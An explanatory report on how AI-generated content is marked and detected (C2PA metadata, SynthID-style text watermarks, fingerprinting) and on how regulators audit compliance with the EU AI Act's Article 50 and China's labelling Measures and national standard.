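# Auditing compliance with machine-readable AI output marking rules

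## How is AI output marked, and how is a mark read?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Laws in the European Union, China and several other places now require the organisations behind these systems to mark their output. A mark is any signal in or attached to the output that software can read as a sign of AI origin. The EU's rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. People mostly do not notice these marks. A detector, which is software designed for a particular mark, reports whether that mark is present.

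When a provider says that it marks its output, a regulator has to check the claim from outside the company. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all the text it generates, and that users could not switch this off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the companies' assurances by what it would take to check them. The only one that could be tested on the deployed system was Anthropic's statement that it inserts no hidden characters and uses no extra units of text, and that statement held up. To check the rest, an outsider needs something that the company has so far not released.

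How much an outsider can check depends on how the mark works. According to a summary by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks providers to use digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and makes storing records of the output optional.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file beside the content, such as the date on a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but signed metadata has a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The main example is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. IPTC interprets the EU Code's description of signed metadata as one that only C2PA meets, although the Code does not name C2PA.

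After an image generator produces an image, the provider's software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. One assertion must record how the file was made. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives a sample entry for an invented product, "Fabrikam Text2Image" version 3.5. The entry lists the tool's name and version, the action "created", and the time, 14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026. The AI mark is the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia in the digitalSourceType field. It means that a trained model made the whole item without existing media as its main input. Other values cover photographs altered with AI and composites with at least one AI-generated part.

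The software then computes a hash of the image, a short string calculated from the file's data. If even one pixel changes, the hash no longer matches. C2PA calls this link between record and content the hard binding, and every standard record must contain exactly one. Next, the software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the package of assertions, claim and signature a manifest. The manifest is usually inside the image file, but it can also be in a separate file or online.

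*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software reads the mark. The software first looks for a signed manifest. It then checks the signature, and checks that the signer has a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers. Finally, it recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. An auditor can do all this without asking the provider for anything, because the specification is open and the key for checking signatures is public.

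A successful check shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer told the truth. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who generates an image, strips out its marks, and signs a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate and a statement that a camera took the picture. The forgery can pass until someone reports the theft. The three checks also don't require the AI value to be present, so a manifest could pass all of them and still fail as an AI mark. An auditor therefore has to open the manifest and read the field.

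Signed metadata is also easy for anyone to delete, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. The standard's remedy is a soft binding, which is a watermark in the content or a fingerprint of it that can be used to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

Free-form text, such as a paragraph copied from a chat window, is harder to mark because, unlike a PDF or Office document, it has no file around it to hold a metadata manifest. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from December 2025, added a way to embed a manifest in the text itself. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, explains that Unicode has 256 invisible "variation selector" characters, one for each possible value of a byte. Software can therefore write a whole manifest as a run of these characters. According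 to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a page for one software library that does this, the characters persist when someone copies and pastes the text. Retyping the text, or running it through a program that deletes invisible characters, would still remove the entire mark.

### Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark is a signal embedded in content through changes too slight for people to notice. An encoder program makes these changes to the data of an image or recording, and a matching decoder recovers the signal. The signal usually carries information about the content's origin or a reference number that leads to it. Engineers can make a watermark fragile, so that mild changes destroy it, or robust, so that it survives certain alterations. A marking rule needs robust watermarks because files change constantly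 as people resize and repost them. Robust methods do not exist for every type of content, and Young and colleagues mention black-and-white images as a gap.

A detector has to match the encoder that made the watermark, so one company's detector cannot find another company's watermark. IPTC points out that fact-checkers must for now upload an image to each provider's system in turn. A provider can keep its detector for its own staff, license it to selected parties such as journalists and platforms, or open it to everyone. If the detector is open to everyone, an attacker can alter an image repeatedly and query the detector each time until it no longer registers the mark. Young and colleagues want safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a provider releases a detector to the public.

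A watermark detector can mislead even when it correctly finds a mark. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to erase an insignificant detail from a genuine photograph, and the tool correctly marks the saved file. A service that reads only the watermark may then present the whole photograph as AI-generated, whereas one that also reads the manifest can show where the edit was made. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a manifest check, a watermark check and a fingerprint lookup could return for a single file. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of those relied on a matching C2PA hash, either in the file's own manifest or in one that the watermark led to. These problems of interpretation matter more to a fact-checker than to an auditor of marking, who mainly wants to know whether the signal is present.

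### Watermarks in text

Text can't be marked by adjusting pixels, as an image can, and a reader can see any change to its wording. Anthropic's watermark adds no hidden characters, so its signal must lie in the choice among words that would all have fit.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, sorts the watermarks that work inside the model by whether they enter during training, in the finished model's parameters, in the probabilities for the next token, or in the draw. The best-known scheme that works on the probabilities uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and makes every green token slightly more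 likely. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens. Text with far more of them than expected by chance probably came from the model.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and on which Anthropic's watermark builds, steers the draw of each token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number, the seed. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary several scores of 0 or 1, called g-values, one for each round of a knockout tournament. The scores look random, but anyone with the key and the same four tokens can recompute them. The software then draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for that round advances, and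 the software breaks ties at random.

In an example step with three rounds and eight candidates, the text so far ends in "the weather will be", and the model considers three continuations.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cold | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the eight draws are four "mild", two "cold" and two "wet". In round 1, "cold" beats "mild", "wet" beats "mild", "mild" meets "mild" and advances, and "cold" ties with "wet", which wins the toss. That leaves "cold", "mild" and two copies of "wet". In round 2, "mild" beats "cold", and "wet" meets "wet" and advances. In round 3, "mild" beats "wet" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word. Its three g-values are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67.

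The reader sees an ordinary word that the model was likely to produce anyway. Dathathri and colleagues show that with two competitors in each match, the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over the random seeds. Using more competitors gives a stronger signal but shifts the probabilities. Their experiments generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates, so efficient implementations calculate the outcome directly.

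The detector does not need the language model. It takes a text, recomputes the seed at each position from the key and the four preceding tokens, looks up the g-values of the token that actually follows, and averages them all. For a text of *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

Score = (sum of all g-values) / (*m* × *T*)

Text generated without the key should score about 0.5 on average, like a run of coin tosses. Watermarked text should score somewhat higher, so the detector compares the score with a threshold.

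A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage because it raises the average g-value only slightly, and chance variation in that average shrinks as the passage gets longer. Suppose a watermark raises the average from 0.50 to 0.51. A passage of 50 tokens with 30 rounds gives 1,500 g-values. If these behave like independent coin tosses, their average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.013 through chance alone, which is more than the 0.01 increase from the watermark. A passage of 800 tokens gives 24,000 g-values, and the typical chance difference falls to about 0.003, roughly a third of the increase.

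The other factor is entropy, which is how much choice the model has at each step. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the candidates will be "Paris". A match between two copies of "Paris" has the same result whatever the key, so adding rounds doesn't help. Computer code and short factual answers contain many such steps. Nemecek and colleagues had two openly downloadable models write programs with and without SynthID-Text, starting from the same random seed. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical in both versions, so no detector could tell those pairs apart. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models also tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves fewer choices for a watermark to influence.

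The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, and its detector returns only a score for one key. Other schemes can carry a short payload, such as a model version or an account number. Because the g-values depend on a secret key, an outsider with an unlabelled paragraph from Gemini or Claude cannot compute its score unless the provider shares the key or runs the detector for them. Some schemes let anyone verify a mark with a public key, so this dependence on the provider is a design choice.

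### Logging and fingerprinting

A provider can also keep a record of its output without altering it. With logging, it stores the text or file and later searches the store for a match. With fingerprinting, it stores a short descriptor computed from the content. An ordinary hash would find only exact copies, so fingerprinting systems for images, audio and video mostly use a "soft" hash, which is computed from a reduced version of the content and stays the same after minor edits. Two different images occasionally produce the same descriptor (a collision), so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. Storage becomes expensive at scale, especially for video, and logging every conversation with a chatbot raises a privacy problem.

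Neither method puts a mark in the output, so an outsider has no signal to find. Identifying the output depends entirely on the provider's database and the provider's willingness to search it.

### Detectors, style classifiers and error rates

The AI detection tools that schools and publishers use on essays estimate from style whether a person or a machine wrote the text, without using a key or an embedded signal. Their developers train them on human and machine writing, or use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is. These classifiers need no cooperation from the AI provider, but their accuracy depends on how different machine text is from human text, and that difference may shrink as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues report that classifiers do poorly on kinds of text outside their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. OpenAI, the maker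 of ChatGPT, withdrew its own classifier in 2023, citing low accuracy.

A watermark detector tests for one signal tied to one key. It will miss text from a provider that uses no watermark, and it will flag a person's own essay if a watermarked model edited it, because the mark shows that the model was involved, not who wrote the text. Only the watermark detector is directly useful for an audit, because a classifier might correctly identify a text as machine-written without showing whether the provider had marked it.

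Both tools make mistakes, and two rates describe how often. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags. If a detector flags 390 of 1,000 marked texts and 10 of 1,000 unmarked ones, its true-positive rate is 39% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Nemecek and colleagues measured these rates for the open-source SynthID-Text on prose passages of 200 tokens. If a provider marked all its output, an auditor who simply counted flags would wrongly conclude that it marked well under half.

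A stricter detection threshold wrongly flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more marked ones. Google's released detector uses two thresholds and can return "uncertain" for scores between them.

For an auditor with a single item in hand, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it survives | Who can read it | What its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Exact copying of the file; any edit breaks the hash match, and anyone can strip the data out | Anyone, with open software | In a file fresh from the provider, that nothing is embedded (a separate manifest may exist); in a file that has circulated, very little |
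| Watermark in images, audio or video | Some alterations, if it is the robust kind; skilled attackers can remove it | Whoever has the matching detector | That there was no mark, that someone removed it, or that the detector belongs to another provider |
| Watermark in text | Light editing, but not thorough rewording or translation | Whoever holds the key, or has access to the provider's detector | Little if the text is short or predictable; more if it is long and varied and comes straight from the model |
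| Logging and fingerprinting | Removal of every signal in the file; soft hashes also tolerate minor edits | Whoever can search the provider's database | That the database holds no match, because the provider never stored the item or because the item has changed too much |

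## What does the EU's marking rule require?

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article also lists exceptions. An auditor therefore has to establish that the rule covered the provider, system and output on the relevant date, that the output carries a mark, that other people can detect the mark, and that the marking and detection work well enough to meet the technical standard.

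The Article defines few of these terms. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. An auditor who follows them may be using an interpretation that a court later finds too strict or too lenient.

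### Which providers and outputs the rule covers

The duty falls on the provider of the AI system, such as a chatbot or an image app, not on the supplier of the model inside it. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another firm's generative system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use their output inside it, although incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough on its own. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, but systems that serve only scientific research are. The provider must mark a picture even when a private user is exempt from labelling it, as with a deepfake made for a family Christmas card.

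The rule covers any AI-generated audio, image, video or text, including material that mixes human and AI work. In a video, both the pictures and the sound need marks. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user) writes an email for a person to read, the email needs a mark, but the agent's intermediate reasoning and its requests to websites do not.

The Article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially change the user's input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Because the rule is meant to let people tell AI output from other material, the Commission also excludes content that people never see or act on, and a few cases where it finds that marking would achieve little.

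| Output | Does it need a mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An essay, a report or an ordinary chat reply | Yes | Synthetic text |
| A summary, or a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes | More than standard editing |
| A translation, a grammar correction or a transcript of a conversation | No | Standard editing or minor change |
| A photograph with adjusted colours or a blurred background | No | Standard editing or minor change |
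| A photograph with a person added or a face replaced | Yes | Substantial change |
| Computer code, including the comments in it | No | Meant for a computer to process |
| Single words, image captions and interface labels | No | Very short output |
| Messages between machines that nobody reads | No | No human audience |
| Directions from a car's built-in navigation system | Yes, but metadata alone can be enough | Closed product and low risk of deception |
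| Technical documents for a fixed group of staff | No, if safeguards keep them inside the organisation | Little benefit to the public |
| Live scenes in a game that nobody records | No, if marking is infeasible and players know that AI made them | Content disappears at once |

Only some of these exemptions have a firm basis in the Act. Translation falls under an exception in the Article itself, though people may dispute whether a translation is really a minor change. The Article contains no exemption for source code, which is text, so an unmarked program is lawful under the Commission's interpretation but not under the wording of the law. The exemption makes little practical difference, because text watermarks work poorly on code anyway. When a chatbot explains a program to its user, the explanation is ordinary text and presumably still needs a mark.

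Some edits are hard to classify. The Commission counts deleting a photograph's background as a minor change, but it requires a mark when a tool removes people or objects in a way that alters the meaning. Deleting the crowd behind a politician arguably fits both descriptions. The Commission accepts that such cases need individual assessment, so auditors have good reason to test with requests that clearly fall under the rule.

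A chatbot can write an essay, translate a letter and produce a program, but only the essay needs a mark. An audit should therefore report the marking rate, which is the share of outputs covered by the duty that carry the required mark. If an auditor collects 1,000 replies, of which 300 are code and 100 are translations, and finds marks on 570 of the other 600, the marking rate is 95%. Dividing by all 1,000 replies would give 57% and make a largely compliant provider look seriously noncompliant.

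### What counts as marked and detectable

The European Commission considers a mark machine-readable if software can easily identify, recognise and extract it without human help. A visible label can accompany such a mark but cannot replace it. The Act does not prescribe a technique, but its preamble gives watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints as examples. One technique is enough if it meets the quality requirements. A provider may use a mark supplied by the model's developer or an outside firm, but the provider remains responsible for showing that the result complies.

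Logging fits awkwardly in that list because it leaves no signal in the output. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues treat logging and fingerprinting as optional extras that cannot meet the quality requirements by themselves. The Code binds only its signatories, so a provider that hasn't signed could still try to defend a system that relies on logs, but would have to show that people can use the system to identify AI content.

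Detectability is a separate duty, so a provider that marks everything but offers no means of detection breaks the rule, according to the Guidelines. The detector must give a result that people can read and be available to those who may come across the content. The Commission wants providers to rely on publicly available, industry-standard detectors. Where no standard exists, as with watermarks today, a provider may use its own detector for the time being. The rule does not require a notice on the content itself, but someone who wants to check an item must be able to get an answer at that moment.

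An auditor can check this part of the rule by trying to obtain the detector, without examining any marks. A provider that keeps its detector for its own staff, which was common before the rule applied, now has a compliance problem even if its watermark is excellent. However, the Code lets providers limit access to detectors for plain text to verified experts, including market surveillance authorities.

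Marks need not identify the user. The Commission notes that the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that EU data protection law restricts any use of personal data in the process. A mark that does not name the account holder is therefore not evidence of a weak system.

### What "technically feasible" does to the rule

The four quality requirements sound alike, but the European Commission gives each its own meaning:

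- Effective: the solution detects the provider's marks and lets people tell its AI output from other content.
- Reliable: it does this accurately under normal conditions, across the kinds of content the system produces.
- Robust: it continues to do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: marking and detection work across different companies' systems and techniques.

The Commission judges the provider's solution as a whole, so a strong technique can make up for the limits of a weaker one.

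On a close reading, the words "as far as this is technically feasible" apply only to the Article's second sentence, on quality. The first sentence, which requires output to be marked and detectable, has no such limit. On this reading, an auditor has to discuss feasibility when an essay or image has a weak mark, but not when it has no mark. The Commission departs from this reading in one place, where it accepts that marking live, unrecorded content may be infeasible.

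Whether a provider's marking is good enough to comply depends on what the provider could reasonably have done, given the considerations named in the Article, which are the limits of each type of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Feasibility is an objective standard that does not depend on a particular company's resources. A solution is feasible if engineers can build it into that kind of system with available technology and methods, so a small firm cannot use a lack of staff as an excuse. Providers do not have to use a solution that nobody has yet developed or put on the market.

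The Commission weighs the cost of a technique against how much it helps people recognise AI content. It considers the cost potentially disproportionate only in the narrow cases in the last three rows of the table above. A public chatbot provider that skipped watermarking to save money would find little support in this part of the Guidelines.

The state of the art is what the technical community accepts as good practice, which excludes research that is still experimental. Providers have to adapt their solutions as it changes, so an unaltered watermark that complies in 2026 could fall short in 2028. An audit finding on quality is therefore valid only for the date it was made.

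Nemecek and colleagues measured a 39% true-positive rate for the open-source SynthID-Text on short prose passages. Neither the Guidelines nor the Code sets a minimum rate, so an auditor could not tell from that figure alone whether a chatbot with the same result breaks the law. The auditor would have to ask whether a clearly better watermark is available for that kind of chatbot, whether experts accept it as good practice, and whether its cost is proportionate. They would also have to ask how much of the weakness comes from the shortness of the passages, which providers can't control. If a better and accepted method exists at a reasonable cost, 39% starts to look like a breach. Competent auditors could disagree about the answer to each of these questions.

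One such dispute already exists over plain text. Bontcheva and colleagues state that free-form text cannot transport metadata, so they accept a watermark as its only mark. But C2PA had published its method for embedding a manifest in plain text six months before the final Code appeared. It is hard to call the method infeasible, since working software exists. It is much less clear whether the method is "generally acknowledged" good practice, because the mark can easily disappear.

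It is also unclear whether some short replies need a mark. The Commission excludes outputs such as single words and captions from the rule. The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens. A chat reply of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, seems too long for the Commission's examples and too short for the Code's explicit requirement. An auditor who finds no mark in such a reply should be cautious about calling it a violation.

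### When the duty began

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Newer systems got no extra time. The legislators said they wanted to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. The extension for older systems has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

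An auditor who finds an unmarked picture needs to know when the system came onto the market and when it made the picture. Output made before 2 August needs no mark, and the European Commission does not ask providers to add one retroactively. Output made from 2 August through 1 December needed a mark only if the system was new. Since 2 December, the requirement has applied regardless of the system's age.

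The dates matter for two of the largest providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was using Content Credentials and the SynthID watermark, had extended them to audio, and planned to cover text as standards matured. OpenAI could cite the transitional period because ChatGPT was on the market long before August. Anthropic's announcement covered Claude models released after 2 August. That alone would not be enough for older models still available in the EU, because the duty has applied to them too since 2 December.

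The law does not specify whether an existing chatbot keeps its transitional treatment when the provider puts a new model behind it. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category with much heavier duties, the European Union made clear that a significant change in design ends the transitional treatment, but it wrote no equivalent for marking. A provider could argue that its chatbot was still the old system, and an authority could argue that the new model made it a new one. The answer now matters only for output from those four months.

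### What the Code changes

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. In July the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states have their representatives, assessed it as adequate for showing compliance. Section 1 of the Code is for providers and contains four commitments:

1. Signatories mark their audio, image, video and text output, normally with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.
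2. They offer a way to detect those marks and present the result clearly to the people who check.
3. They make marking and detection effective, reliable, robust and interoperable across all their techniques taken together.
4. They test their solutions before release and regularly afterwards, document how they comply, train staff and cooperate with the authorities.

Bontcheva and colleagues write that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In amending the AI Act, the European Union also said that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards, the official technical standards of EU product law, usually do give that presumption. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers until someone shows otherwise. An authority may still find that a Code signatory's marking falls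 short.

Signing the Code still brings a considerable practical advantage. For signatories, the European Commission says that it and the national authorities will focus on whether the company has carried out the Code's measures. Adherence can also reduce a fine. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the advantage for that section.

A provider that stays outside the Code must show by other means that it complies and explain why those means are adequate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and access. According to its guidance on the Code, different national authorities will assess alternative measures individually, so one authority could in principle accept a technique that another rejects.

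The Code makes a signatory's compliance easier to audit, because whether a company added the two kinds of mark it promised is mostly a matter of fact, while whether a watermark is good enough under the state of the art is open to argument. The Code states that signatories need to meet its mandatory measures, those with the word "will", to comply with Article 50(2). That is probably too strong for a voluntary document, since the Commission accepts other adequate ways of complying, so a missed measure is better treated as strong evidence of a breach than as the breach itself.

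About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November the number was 266. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. The figure of 103 overstates the number of AI providers, because firms that sell marking tools can also sign that section. The image generator Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs were not on the November list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign face the heavier burden of explanation.

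### Who enforces the rule, and with what powers

Three kinds of public body enforce Article 50. Each member state has one or more market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, including the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain systems directly. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions.

Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office has exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, such as AI in medical devices and other regulated products. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all come from companies that develop their own models, so the AI Office is responsible for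 overseeing their marking. If a Spanish start-up builds an image app on another company's model, the Spanish authority is responsible.

A national authority that suspects a violation by a provider the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can also complain, and authorities can act without a complaint.

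National authorities get their powers mainly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems. They can demand documents and technical information, inspect premises without warning, open investigations and order a company to correct a fault. They can also acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. For marking, that appears to allow an official to open an ordinary account and collect output without telling the provider. Article 74 also gives authorities access to training data and, under strict conditions, source code, but only for high-risk systems. Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk, so an authority would have to rely on its general power to demand information.

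The AI Office has the same general powers, and the amendment spells out how it may use them. It can:

- ask for information informally, or require it by a formal decision
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it
- order a company to keep data that may serve as evidence
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

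The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it can open a formal investigation, but it can use many of these powers earlier. A company under investigation may offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that it has broken the rules. It must publish its final decisions, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

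The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000. Misleading answers to the authorities can bring a separate fine. If a company refuses to cooperate or ignores a decision, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover per day.

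### Enforcement so far

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the marking rule applied, and most were late. Euronews (2025) reported that September that Ireland had designated about 15 authorities. Each country also needs a single point of contact for the AI Act. By March 2026 the Commission had listed eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

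Only rough information is available on which states had finished designating their authorities. In April, The Machine Herald (2026), a site with machine-written articles, found completed designations in the Commission's register for Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and pending ones for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both of the authorities the Act requires, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named none. This test is slightly too strict for marking, because the second authority deals with the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Some of the 12 may already have had the authority that matters for marking. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate an authority.

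These delays matter less for the best-known chatbots, which the AI Office oversees, than for the many smaller apps that run on someone else's model. In a country without an authority, nobody at national level can demand such an app's documents or fine its provider.

At EU level, the AI Office has opened a tool for public complaints about the systems it supervises and another for whistleblowers, as Gao reported in August. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on 17 September. Brinsa compares the agenda to that of a regulator with a caseload, but an agenda is weak evidence of cases. The transitional period also limited what the authorities could do, because until 2 December the provider of any system on the market before August could cite it to explain missing marks.

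## What do China and other countries require?

China's marking rule took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's, and Chinese regulators have already ordered services offline for breaking it. The Chinese rule specifies the metadata field, including its name and permitted values, while the EU requires marks that work well but lets providers choose the technique. An inspector can therefore settle most questions of compliance with the Chinese rule by reading the metadata of a file taken directly from an image generator.

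### The Chinese Measures and the national standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rule in March 2025 with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, provides an English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The technical details are in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, published in full in the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). The rule and the standard took effect on the same day.

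China requires anyone who offers AI generation to the public there, including through a programming interface, to label generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add both an "explicit label" that people can see or hear and an "implicit label" in the file's metadata.

Visible labels are compulsory where output could confuse or mislead the public. An older rule on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, already required them for such content, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records. The standard's list of typical cases is long enough to take in most consumer products: chatbots, writing tools, voice cloning, face swapping, music, and the generation of images and video from text. It also fixes how the labels look and sound:

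- On a picture, the label combines "AI" (or the Chinese for it) with the word for "generated" or "synthesised". It sits at an edge or corner, and its characters are at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side.
- On a video, a label of the same size appears in the opening frames for at least two seconds.
- In audio, the provider adds a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
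- In text, a small raised "AI" at the beginning, end or middle is enough.

Article 5 of the Measures requires providers to record in each generated file's metadata that AI made the content, who the provider is, and a reference number for the item. This duty applies whether or not the content could mislead the public.

Watermarks are optional in China. The Measures encourage them, and the standard permits them but states in an annex that it does not require them. A provider that uses no watermark can comply fully there, but would breach its commitments if it had signed the EU Code.

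This leaves a gap for free-form text. The metadata requirement applies to files, and a chatbot provider can put its visible label on the chat window instead of in the reply. Text copied from a reply may therefore have no mark, even if the provider has followed the rules.

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, who act under other laws. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, also notes that the sanctions come from outside the Measures. An inspector who finds a missing label therefore needs a basis in another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law, to impose a penalty.

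### Platforms, app stores and users

Article 6 of China's Measures requires social networks and video sites to read the metadata of what their users upload and tell viewers how certain it is that the content came from AI. The national standard has a code for each level of certainty. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Code in the metadata |
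|---|---|---|
| A metadata label that identifies the item as AI-generated | The item is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the user declares that AI made the item | The item may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The item is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name or code and its own reference number to the file. The standard allows only one metadata label per file, so the platform has to complete the existing record rather than attach a second one. An auditor can test much of this without the platform's help by uploading a correctly marked picture and checking whether the notice appears.

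In China, app stores must ask developers whether their app offers generative AI and, if so, check the labelling documents. Providers must also submit labelling material when they register an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. The regulator may therefore have a company's description of its marks before anyone tests an output. An inspector can compare outputs with that description, though it is not evidence that the marks are there.

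Users must declare AI content that they post. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or offer tools for doing so.

A provider may lawfully supply a picture without a visible label only if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months. The Chinese text, in the Cyberspace Administration's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, requires these logs to record who received the content, a detail missing from the English translation. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata is still required.

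### Inspecting one file

Suppose an inspector uses an ordinary account with a Chinese image service to generate and download a PNG of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. The inspector first checks the visible label. Its characters must be at least 5% of 1,024 pixels tall, or just over 51 pixels. A label 40 pixels high would fail, as would one in the middle of the image or one that reads only "AI".

The inspector then opens the metadata. The standard requires a field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name, containing one string with seven entries. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, adopted six guides on where to put this field in different kinds of file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content* dates the adoption to 28 August 2025, four days before the rule took effect. According to Digital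 Policy Alert, the image guide uses XMP, a common metadata format, and covers JPEG, PNG, WebP and several other file types.

| Entry | What a sound file contains | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, because the provider knows that its own system made the picture | No value, or 2 or 3 |
| ContentProducer | The provider's name or code | No value, or another company's name |
| ProduceID | A number that the provider gives to this picture alone | No value, or the same number on another picture |
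| ReservedCode1 | Optional data to protect the record | Nothing, since the provider may leave it unused |
| ContentPropagator | The same as ContentProducer until a platform publishes the picture | No value |
| PropagateID | The same as ProduceID until then | No value |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data for the platform's use | Nothing |

The file also fails if the field is missing or if it contains two such labels. Most of these checks need only one picture, but the inspector has to download at least two to see whether the reference numbers are unique.

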